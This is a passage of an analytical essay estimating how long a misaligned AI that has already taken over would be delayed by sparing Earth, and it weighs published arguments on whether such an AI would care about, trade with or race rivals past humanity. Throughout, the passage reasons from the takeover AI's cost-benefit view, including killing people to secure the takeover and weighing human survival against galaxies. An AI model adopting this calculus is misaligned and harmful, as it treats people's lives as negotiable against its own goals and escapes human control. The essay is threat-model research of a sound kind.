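The formula below comes from no published source and is deliberately crude. Suppose an AI could have doubled its industry n more times on Earth after reaching the heat limit, but does this growing in space instead. If a doubling takes T_E on Earth and T_S in space, the AI falls behind by about

delay = n × (T_S − T_E) + S,

where S is the set-up time, which covers building launchers and getting the first factories running.

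The value of n depends on what the AI would otherwise have done to Earth. It is about 5 for an industry that runs on sunlight, and about 10 for one that uses fusion and lets the surface heat up to 400 K. Boiling away the oceans would raise it to about 21 if industry doubles every two weeks, or 17 if it doubles every year.

If industry doubles as fast in space as on Earth, the only delay is the set-up time. Earth's factories can keep running at the limit and send every new machine they make into space, so total industry grows as fast as before, with a rising share of it off the planet. The table shows the delay when industry doubles more slowly in space, excluding set-up time.

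| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time in space | n = 5 | n = 10 | Oceans boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | The same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 17 days | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months |
| 14 days | 28 days | 10 weeks | 5 months | 10 months |
| 14 days | 8 months | 3 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | 15 months | 15 months | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 17 years |

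The fourth row combines Binder's solar film on Earth with the growth rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury. It shows that a two-week doubling time on Earth doesn't guarantee a short delay. The combination is probably too pessimistic, because an AI that could double its industry in two weeks on Earth would hardly need the five years that Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for making collectors. Growth still seems likely to slow beyond Earth, since the AI couldn't simply copy its plastic panels on the Moon.

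Growth could also be faster in space than on Earth, perhaps near Mercury, where sunlight is far stronger. The formula then gives a negative number, meaning that even an AI that didn't care about Earth would want to leave early. The only drawback of sparing the planet would be any set-up the AI had to rush.

The formula also shows how much longer each doubling would have to take in space to match the published guesses. With n = 10, a one-month delay means each doubling takes only three days longer, which fits an industry that doubles every two weeks on Earth and about 20% more slowly in space. A one-year delay would mean five weeks longer per doubling, and Greenblatt's three years would mean nearly four months. For a total delay of a day or two, industry would have to double in roughly a day. If microscopic machines could make everything on the spot, the energy needed to build solar panels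 would still allow a doubling every few days. Delays of hours therefore depend on technology well beyond anything in the published growth estimates.

The simple formula somewhat overstates the delay when growth is much slower in space than on Earth, because it leaves out what Earth's factories keep exporting after they reach the limit. If they sent all their new machines to space, the delay would fall from five months to under four months in the third row, from six years to three and a half in the fourth, where growth in space is slowest compared with Earth, and from ten years to eight in the last.

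### Set-up time and an early start

An electric launcher that wastes half its power uses about 126 MJ to send a kilogram out of Earth's gravity, and making a kilogram of machinery takes about 100 MJ. Launching would therefore more than halve the mass of machines a fast-growing industry could send. This loss would occur only once, since the machines then multiply in space, and it would delay expansion by a little over one doubling, or about 16 days. An economy that doubles yearly uses several times as much energy for each tonne of growth, so launching would add proportionally less to its energy use and delay it by about four months, or a third of a doubling.

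The launcher itself is a bigger problem, because rockets can't carry billions of tonnes without wrecking the ozone layer. If the launcher took three to six months to build, as Binder expects of most large plants, an industry that doubled every two weeks would reach the heat limit first, after ten weeks. Even if the AI started on the launcher at the beginning of those ten weeks, it would have to wait another three to sixteen weeks at the limit. With n = 10, an AI that ignored the limit could keep growing on Earth for another 20 weeks and finish its launcher without waiting.

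The next table gives the set-up time for three ways of leaving Earth, assuming that industry doubles as fast in space as on Earth. "Fast" means that it doubles every two weeks, and "slow" means every year. For the rockets, set-up time is how long a seed factory takes to grow as large as the industry on Earth.

| Way of leaving | Fast, starting at the limit | Fast, starting five doublings earlier | Slow, starting at the limit | Slow, starting five doublings earlier |
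|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric launcher | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 16 weeks | 3 to 6 months | None |
| Rockets, million-tonne seed | 7 months | 5 months | 16 years | 11 years |
| Rockets, 100-tonne seed | 13 months | 11 months | 29 years | 24 years |

Each month of set-up done before the limit is reached shortens the delay by a month, until none is left. A slow-growing AI would take five years to go from today's energy use to the limit, which is plenty of time to build launchers. A fast-growing AI would have to start before its growth on Earth takes off. A few Starship flights could deliver a 100-tonne seed, and if it landed 13 months before the limit, it would be as large as Earth's industry by the time the limit was reached. This works only if the seed can make every part it needs, including chips.

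Three to six months is also an optimistic estimate for building an electric launcher on Earth. If it took two years, the fast-growing AI would do better to use rockets, with a set-up time of five to seven months plus the time needed to launch the seed.

Sending machines to space early also causes delay if industry grows more slowly there, because machines that leave before the limit would have multiplied faster on Earth. The AI would therefore want to start early on work that takes a fixed time, such as testing seed factories and building launchers, but send machines in bulk only as the limit approached.

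If a fast-growing AI briefly exceeded the heat budget by three doublings, with the oceans absorbing the heat, it would have six more weeks to finish its launchers, and n would fall by up to three.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes a constant doubling time in space, but industry there would probably start slowly and speed up. If the first five of ten doublings took two years each and the rest took one year each, as on Earth, the delay would be five years instead of ten. The early doublings matter most because factories would still depend on parts from Earth, and fixing each mistake would require a new shipment.

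Chip production could narrow the gap between the doubling times on Earth and in space. If chip plants limit growth on Earth, they also limit it in space for as long as space industry imports its chips. Moving panel factories to the Moon would then delay the AI little, because panel production wasn't what limited its growth. Chip plants also use a small enough share of energy that they could keep growing on Earth for some time after other industries reached the limit.

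An AI waiting at the heat limit could also use the time for research. Growing from 640 TW to the full output of the Sun would take 39 more doublings, so a design improvement that shortened each one by a day would make up 39 days of the delay. But an AI that ignored the limit would have more computing power and might find the same improvement sooner.

The formula also leaves out danger. The critic who disputed Matolcsi's estimate pointed out that every extra year on Earth is another year in which a rival AI could appear or an asteroid could hit. The same months of delay would matter more to an AI that was not yet safe from its competitors.

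### The smaller constraints

Moving computing off Earth before other industry would cause little delay and might save time overall. Launching a kilowatt of computers out of Earth's gravity with the same electric launcher would take as much energy as those computers use in 20 to 60 days, depending on the satellite's weight. That would set the computing part of industry back by three to eight weeks. If computing used half the heat budget, moving it to space would let factories double once more on Earth. By the gaps in the first table, that would save 3 to 14 days in a fast expansion and 3 to 12 months in a slow one. The move would therefore save more time than it takes only in a slow expansion. In a fast one, its main use would be to give the launchers useful cargo immediately.

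Radiators covering 3.6 million km² of desert would also shed enough heat to allow one more doubling of industry. At 5 kg per square metre, they would weigh 18 billion tonnes, about as much as all the machinery that industry could make in a month at the heat limit. In a fast expansion, the extra doubling would save at most two weeks, so an AI in a hurry wouldn't build them. An industry that doubled yearly would add about 44 billion tonnes of equipment in its first year at the limit, so the radiators would take up five months of its growth and save it 3 to 12 months. A sunshade would be a much better choice because it would need only about 6 million tonnes to offset the same heat. But it would take weeks or months to reach its position, so a fast-growing AI would have to launch it before reaching the limit.

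Published figures for the corridor give the share of output lost, which is easy to convert into a delay. An AI that gives up a small share f of its output falls about 1.44 f doublings behind. If industry doubled every two weeks, MIRI's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would mean a delay of less than a thousandth of a second. At the same rate, a gap at Mercury's distance wide enough for the whole Sun to shine through would delay expansion by 25 seconds if it moved with Earth, and an empty band all the way round would delay it by three and a half hours. If industry doubled yearly, these delays would be 11 minutes and four days. The extra mass for screens and steering would cause a longer delay. If it made the collectors 10% heavier, the AI would lose two days with two-week doublings and seven weeks with yearly doublings.

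The participant who worked with a two-year delay also asked how an AI that took only a thousandth of the Sun's light at first could avoid losing at least two years. A swarm with a gap and well-aimed radiators could grow past a thousandth, and even one that stopped there could send out probes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate in "Eternity in Six Hours" that, on their assumptions, six hours of the Sun's full output would supply the energy to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the light would need about eight months to collect that much energy, and one that caught half a percent, where Earth's temperature would begin to change noticeably, would need about 50 days.

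Leaving the forests unburned would probably cause a fast-growing AI almost no delay. Power plants like today's take about a month to generate as much energy as it took to build them, compared with ten days for Binder's solar film, so building plants to burn wood would be a poor use of machinery. In a slow expansion, burning the biosphere would supply about a year of energy at the heat limit. By Binder's figures, completely free energy would raise the growth rate of an economy with today's methods from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and a year at the higher rate would bring the expansion forward by less than four months. But wood isn't free, and coal could replace it, so leaving the forests unburned would probably delay the expansion by only a few weeks, which supports Christiano's view that this is a minor item. The formula already counts the land under the forests in n.

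The delay from sparing the oceans is the hardest to estimate. Boiling them away would allow up to 11 more doublings on Earth for an industry that doubles every two weeks, and up to 7 for one that doubles yearly. Forgoing those doublings would delay a fast expansion by one to five months and a slow one by two to seven years. But the AI would probably run out of room for its machinery after ten or eleven doublings, in which case sparing the oceans would add little or nothing to the delay from moving industry.

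In the table below, the industry row assumes that n is between 5 and 10 and that space industry grows between half as fast and as fast as industry on Earth. It also includes set-up time. The delay in the oceans row is added to the delay in the industry row. If space industry doubled only every eight months, the fast figure for moving industry would rise to several years. Christiano's estimate of one month is at the bottom of the fast range and assumes everything goes well in space. Greenblatt's estimate of one to three years for preserving Earth covers the whole fast range, but the delay could be several times longer if expansion doubled yearly.

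| Constraint | Delay if industry doubles every two weeks | Delay if industry doubles every year | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving industry early | 1 to 10 months | 4 months to 10 years | Weak, because nobody has measured how fast industry grows off Earth |
| Moving computing early | 3 to 8 weeks for the computing alone | None, and probably a gain | Fair for the energy, weak for the launcher |
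| Radiators on Earth | 3 to 4 weeks lost, so not worth building | Between 2 months lost and 7 months gained | Weak, because the mass is a guess |
| Sunlight corridor | About 2 days | About 7 weeks | Firm for the size of the gap, weak for the extra mass |
| Sparing the biosphere | A few days at most | Probably weeks, at most 4 months | Fair, because the energy content is well known |
| Sparing the oceans | Probably none, at most 5 months | Probably none, at most 7 years | Firm for the heat, weak for whether an AI could use it |

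## What a delay costs, and whether an AI would accept it

An AI that meant to spread beyond the Solar System could reach fewer galaxies the longer it waited. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a probe that leaves today can reach only galaxies that are now within a certain distance, which make up the reachable universe. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years for anything travelling at the speed of light, and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it.

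### The price of a year

The limit moves inwards by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius r, so a delay of t years loses a share of about

3t / r

of the reachable universe. With r at 16.5 billion, a year costs one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 5 billion. That is about three galaxies. A probe at half the speed of light can go only half as far, but its limit also shrinks half as fast, so it loses the same share. Ord finds that this holds at any speed above about 2% of the speed of light.

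| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 part in 44 trillion | 0.0003 |
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | 0.01 |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 3 |
| Three years | 1 part in 1.7 billion | 9 |
| Ten years | 1 part in 500 million | 30 |

Other estimates roughly agree. Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives the yearly loss as 160 billion stars, enough for one major galaxy. Ord's three average galaxies would contain about as many at his lowest figure for the stars in the reachable universe, which works out at 50 billion per galaxy. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes on the forum LessWrong, estimates the loss at one galaxy every few years, which looks several times too low unless he was counting only the largest. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*,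 argues that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This implies a loss of at most a billionth per year, which is consistent with Ord's figure of 50 million years to lose 1%.

All of this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this isn't settled. Without the acceleration, the AI could lose far less by delaying. Other civilisations could increase the loss. If one were expanding towards us at the same speed as the AI and the two would meet a billion light years away, leaving a year late would move the border half a light year towards us. By the same geometry, the AI would lose seven or eight times the share that Ord calculates.

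The AI might also be able to avoid some of the loss by launching probes while it waited. Armstrong and Sandberg allow six hours of the Sun's output for launching probes to 20 billion galaxies. That comes to about 4 × 10²⁰ J per galaxy, which industry at the heat limit uses in about a week. An AI that already had working probes and launchers could therefore send probes to dozens of galaxies a year, choosing those closest to moving out of reach.

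Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion by killing people. At Ord's rate, a billionth corresponds to five years of delay and a trillionth to less than two days. Christiano's guess of about a month's delay comes to one part in 60 billion, which is within his range. Redwood Research thinks an AI would probably give up less than a billionth by preserving Earth, which fits Greenblatt's upper bound of three years. The slowest case worked out earlier, a ten-year delay for an industry that doubles yearly, comes to two billionths.

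Redwood Research's figure for keeping people only as uploads, around a trillionth, is harder to accept. It allows for a delay of less than two days to reach and scan eight billion people, although Greenblatt expects this to take about as long as moving them into shelters. If the AI paused for a month, it would lose 17 times as much. A trillionth is plausible only if the AI could do the scanning while its industry kept growing.

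### Earth's sunlight compared with a delay

A gap in the collector swarm deprives the AI of some of the Sun's light for as long as people live on Earth. Ord estimates the combined starlight of the reachable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ W, or 10²⁰ times the Sun's output. An AI that gave up the entire Sun forever would lose the same share of that starlight as it would from a delay of less than two thousandths of a second. For an AI heading for other galaxies, the corridor matters only because it slows the early expansion by a few days or weeks.

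The comparison changes for an AI that never leaves the Solar System, which could lose much more by leaving Earth its sunlight than by starting slowly. The Sun should shine for about another 5 billion years, so one year of delay would lose such an AI one part in 5 billion of the remaining sunlight, which happens to match Ord's figure. Giving up the sunlight that lands on Earth, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, would lose it as much as a delay of a little over two years. A gap at Mercury's distance that followed Earth would lose as much as a delay of 70,000 years, and a fixed band as much as one of 37 million years, unless collectors further out caught the light that missed Earth.

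### The argument for sparing Earth

Christiano and Greenblatt both think that an AI might well spare people because it would cost so little. Their reasoning, applied to Earth itself, has four premises:

1. Sparing Earth would cost the AI a tiny share of what it could eventually have.
2. The AI has at least a slight preference for sparing people, or expects something in return.
3. At such a low price, a slight preference is enough.
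4. Nothing makes haste unusually valuable to the AI.

An AI would accept the delay if all four conditions were true of it. If any one were false, the small loss from delaying would not be enough to keep Earth habitable.

### Other costs of leaving people alive

People would take up a far larger share of the AI's initial resources than of the reachable universe, so measuring what they take up against the universe makes it look very small. Housing eight billion people as densely as Bangladesh does would use about 4% of Earth's land, not counting farmland. People also use all 20 TW of the world's energy supply at the start. If the AI left them nine-tenths of it, its own industry would begin 3.3 doublings behind where it would be with the whole supply. This would delay it by about six and a half weeks if industry doubled every two weeks, or by more than three years if it doubled yearly.

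The loss would still be small by Ord's measure, at one part in 1.5 billion in the slow case, and it would shrink as industry grew. At the heat limit, the 20 TW that people use now would be 3% of the AI's power, and going without it would delay the AI by 15 hours in a fast expansion and 17 days in a slow one. Accounting for the objection therefore increases the estimated loss, perhaps by several times for an AI that leaves people's living standards untouched from the first day, but the loss remains far below one part in a million.

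The danger of leaving people alive could matter much more to an AI than the delay. Soares asked why an AI would leave clever opponents alive when they might build a competing superintelligence. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion. By the same arithmetic, if leaving people alive raised a patient AI's risk of losing everything by one in a billion, that would be as bad for it as five years of delay.

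Carl Shulman, who has written widely on advanced AI, replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. All human bodies together use about 1 TW. If the guards used the same amount, they would delay an AI at the heat limit by less than an hour in a fast expansion and by less than a day in a slow one. Christiano likewise thought that an advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion.

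This reply is strongest after the AI has taken power. Until then, humans could still stop it, and killing many of them might improve its odds by several percent. Redwood Research accepts that a very slight preference for keeping humans alive would not prevent those killings. It guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction first, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

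### Whether an AI would care about people

If Anyone Builds It compares humanity to a pile of forty-one stones. You could keep such a pile in your house with almost no effort, but you have no reason to. Most people don't put out sugar for the nearest anthill, either. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would probably have no more reason to feed eight billion humans, even though their bodies need only 800 GW in total.

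Christiano thinks it would be surprising if an AI had no preference at all about the species that built it. Minds seem to acquire their preferences in a messy way, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident of complete indifference. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of the world's yearly output, which is about $100, on protecting landscapes, treating fictional characters with respect, and honouring gods that most of the spenders don't believe in. Christiano could see a 50% chance that an AI wouldn't care at all, but not a 90% chance.

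Soares mostly objects to the form an AI's caring would take. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects a very capable AI to produce whatever version of that thing it liked best. He compares this with people who want to preserve nature but might, if they could, remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste. An AI's version of humanity might be just as altered, so Soares doesn't count such cases as survival.

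A critic of Christiano's view argued that if an AI picked up a trillionth part of kindness from human data, it could as easily pick up a trillionth part of cruelty or a taste for power over others. Greenblatt thinks preferences aimed specifically at harming people are unlikely to survive the AI's own reflection, and he gives them about an 8% chance of causing mass death. Nobody can test this on a superhuman AI, but the critic's point weakens any argument that relies on small, accidental preferences, because those preferences could be harmful as well as kind.

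### Payment and trade

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them in exchange for something. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky considers the simplest trade, in which people offer the AI their work. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country needs 26 hours to make its own hot dogs and buns, and the less productive one needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, those times fall to 25 and 45 hours.

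The result assumes that both sides keep their land and keep working, so it doesn't show that the stronger country would trade when it could take the land and use it better. Horses did useful work for people until cars arrived, and then many owners sold them for slaughter because they were no longer worth the cost of feeding. Human labour would have to be worth more to the AI than any other use of the same land and sunlight, which is very unlikely once it can build better workers.

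Threats would add little to people's bargaining power. An AI would never concede more than it would lose in a fight, and an AI able to release a pathogen or ruin harvests could fight without losing much. People would have to threaten to destroy enough industry to delay the AI longer than sparing them would. They might manage this early on, but the AI would grow stronger every month, and it would need some reason to keep the deal later.

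Greenblatt puts more weight on trade with parties elsewhere. An AI might one day meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each expects the other to reason the same way. Christiano suggested that a surviving human civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat people well. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind.

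Soares grants that an AI might sell stored brain scans to aliens, but calls this relying on the charity of strangers. He also doubts that humans would attract the highest bids, since a distant civilisation could want so many other things. This kind of trade doesn't require a habitable Earth either. Scans would take fewer resources to keep than people, and an AI could sell them to a wider range of buyers, or later rebuild a town or a planet for a buyer who wanted one. Greenblatt replies that anyone who cares enough about people to pay for them would probably also care whether they wanted to be scanned. That seems reasonable, but trade is still a stronger argument for some form of survival than for leaving the surface alone.

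After a long discussion of his notes, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 35% that an AI would intrinsically care enough about keeping people alive to devote more than one part in 10 billion of its resources to it. He estimated a chance of about 75% that trade would give it enough reason to do so, assuming that the AI takes such trade seriously and nobody offers more for something else. One part in 10 billion would cover a six-month delay, which is enough for much of the range of possible delays if expansion is fast, but little of the range if it is slow. A reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15%.

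### Whether a slight preference is enough

Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares an AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who has a fortune of $170 billion. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up the same share of its income as Arnault would give up of his fortune by handing over $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he is rich. On the same scale, a delay of one month would be equivalent to about $3, a year to $34 and ten years to $340.

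Critics replied that Arnault does give money away. His donations of around $100 million are one part in 1,700 of his fortune, and more than a million times as much as $77. One critic thought a fairer comparison would be a founder whose small company Arnault had seized and built into an empire, and who asked to keep receiving the $77 a year it used to earn. Arnault might well agree to that. Yudkowsky's answer is that a rich man who spent $77 on each of many random things would run out of money after about 2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. This argument applies poorly to humanity, which isn't a random item because it made the AI and was already living on the planet where the AI began.

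Yudkowsky says he intends his Arnault analogy to refute only the claim that an AI will leave people alone because the Solar System is large, whatever the AI's preferences. He is right about that, and Christiano doesn't dispute it. The analogy therefore doesn't rebut anyone who has a separate reason to expect the AI to care a little about people.

A more serious objection is that the AI would lose a great deal in absolute terms. A billionth of the reachable universe is still 20 galaxies, each with billions of stars. Bostrom calculated that the 10¹³ stars of the local supercluster could power enough computers to run 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once, so every second of delay forgoes about 10²⁹ lives. Even with ordinary bodies and only ten billion people per star, the loss is over ten trillion lives a second. An AI that valued resources for its own goal in this way would need a strong attachment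 to Earth to outweigh the loss of even one galaxy.

The disagreement is about how the AI weighs different goods. Let w be the value it puts on sparing Earth, u(R) the value of resources R, and s the share it loses through the delay. It spares Earth if

w > u(R) − u(R(1 − s)).

If the AI values each extra galaxy as much as the last, u(R) is proportional to R, and the right-hand side is the full value of the galaxies it gives up. It would then accept a year's delay only if Earth were worth more to it than three galaxies. If the AI instead values each doubling of its resources equally, u(R) is the logarithm of R, and the right-hand side is close to s, however large the universe is. It would then accept a year's delay if it cared about Earth more than one five-billionth as much as about nearly tripling its resources.

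Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss from delay is what matters, so humanity has little reason to hurry. But he weighs delay against things that scale with the whole future, such as the chance of reaching it or the quality of what people do there, and Earth's survival doesn't scale that way. An AI could therefore accept Ord's reasoning and still value one planet less than three galaxies.

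One reader of Redwood Research's notes gave an example of the same point. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1% of his budget on apples, because he would always rather have another peach. Greenblatt answered that this describes a slight preference, whereas he means a willingness to give up a small amount of resources. He said even fairly strict utilitarians would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. People seem to care about how they treat those who already exist, as well as how matter ends up arranged.

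Other critics replied that this is a human quirk that a highly capable mind would be unlikely to share, since ignoring scale would make it worse at almost everything. Yudkowsky similarly argues that even if training gave an AI a hundred jumbled goals, at least one would probably have no limit, and the AI could always serve that goal a little better with a little more energy. But its other goals could still carry enough weight that it would want endless computation and yet refuse to kill its makers for it. I don't see how to settle from first principles how often training would produce such a mind, and today's AI systems are poor evidence about what a far more capable one would want on reflection.

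A slight preference for sparing Earth could also fail in practice. Human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny goals that differ from their other work, even when doing so would take almost no resources. Sparing Earth takes thousands of decisions about where to build and when to stop. If an AI chose to spare Earth 99% of the time at each of 500 steps, it would have less than a 1% chance of doing so at every step. An AI that made the choice once and enforced it would avoid this problem, and an AI that runs a whole industrial expansion should be better at following a plan than a human company is. Greenblatt puts the chance that slight motivation fails, for reasons including this one, at about 20%.

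### Rival AIs

Christiano thinks competition between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Expanding faster barely increases the total that the AIs can eventually have, but it can let one AI take much more of that total from the others. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every two weeks, and later divide everything in proportion to the size of their industries. An AI that fell three days behind would end up with 46% instead of 50%. That loss of nearly 4% of everything is over twenty billion times the share that cosmic expansion puts out of reach in three days.

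The next table shows what happens if sparing Earth costs an AI a month.

| | Rival spares Earth | Rival ignores Earth |
|---|---|---|
| AI spares Earth | 50% each, less one part in 60 billion | AI 18%, rival 82% |
| AI ignores Earth | AI 82%, rival 18% | 50% each |

Each AI does better by ignoring Earth, whatever its rival does, but if both ignore it they gain almost nothing. The problem could be worse if the AIs were competing for galaxies rather than industry. Probes that travel at the same speed arrive in the order they left, so the AI that launched first could reach every galaxy before its rival.

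When the economy grows more slowly, a delay of a given length reduces the AI's share less, but the delays are longer. If industry doubled every year, a one-month delay would reduce the AI's share only to 49%. A four-month delay would reduce it to 44%, and a ten-year delay to 0.1%.

The AIs could avoid a race by agreeing that all of them will spare Earth, or by dividing the galaxies in advance so that speed no longer matters. They would have good reason to, since a war could leave all of them far worse off than a month's delay would. They could check compliance on Earth fairly easily, because hundreds of terawatts of heat are hard to hide, but seed factories in the asteroid belt would be harder to watch. Greenblatt treats a race as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial share by sparing people.

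Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. The race would then probably end before industry reached the heat limit, leaving the winner free to wait. People who expect AI to advance more gradually, as Christiano does, should worry more about races, even though they tend to think an AI is more likely to care about humans.

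### Impatience and attachment to Earth

An AI might also prefer to have things sooner. Economists describe this preference with a discount rate ρ, the share of its value that something loses for each year of waiting. A short delay of t years then reduces the value by a share of about ρt. At 1% a year, well within the range used for public projects, a month's delay would make the AI lose 0.08% of the value of everything it hoped to gain, about 50 million times the loss from cosmic expansion.

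Redwood Research draws the line where a month's delay loses much more than one part in a million of the value. An AI would reach that line with a discount rate of 0.0012% a year. At that rate, it would value something 58,000 years away half as much as the same thing now, and it would see almost no value in reaching Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is 2.5 million light years away. Even such slight impatience would make the AI care mostly about the Sun and the nearer stars of our own galaxy, and Ord's figures would no longer measure what it lost by waiting.

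Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value to them by the time they won, and because they would be more willing to accept a deal with people. Both points seem right for an AI that discounts by 10% or more a year. They don't help much against one that discounts by a hundredth of a percent a year, because the years needed for a takeover would hardly matter to it.

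Finally, an AI might have a goal that concerns Earth in particular, such as Christiano's example of an AI that wants to turn the planet into a giant data centre. An AI trained to serve people might want to remake Earth according to some measure it learned in training, such as economic output, natural beauty or obedience to the law. No number of distant galaxies would compensate such an AI for leaving Earth alone, so the small loss from delay would be irrelevant. It might still save lives by moving people into shelters or off the planet, but this would not preserve the surface.

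### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt is one of the few people to have put probabilities on most of these steps, all of them assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that even then the motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and works. He also gives a 30% chance that the motive would be strong enough for the AIs to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it, which would overcome most of the obstacles. He originally estimated a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it would kill everyone, but raised these to about 35% and 25% after the discussion.

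Christiano similarly puts the overall chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. Shulman agreed with nearly all of his argument. He added that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so a forecast of near-certain death should be very well supported. Soares replied that his essay was about a truly indifferent AI, and that he had not tried to settle there whether a real AI would be indifferent.

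These are the odds that people survive in some form, possibly only in shelters or as uploads. Earth stays habitable only if an AI has a strong enough motive to accept months or years of delay when it could keep people alive more easily in other ways, so the odds of that must be lower than his figures for survival.
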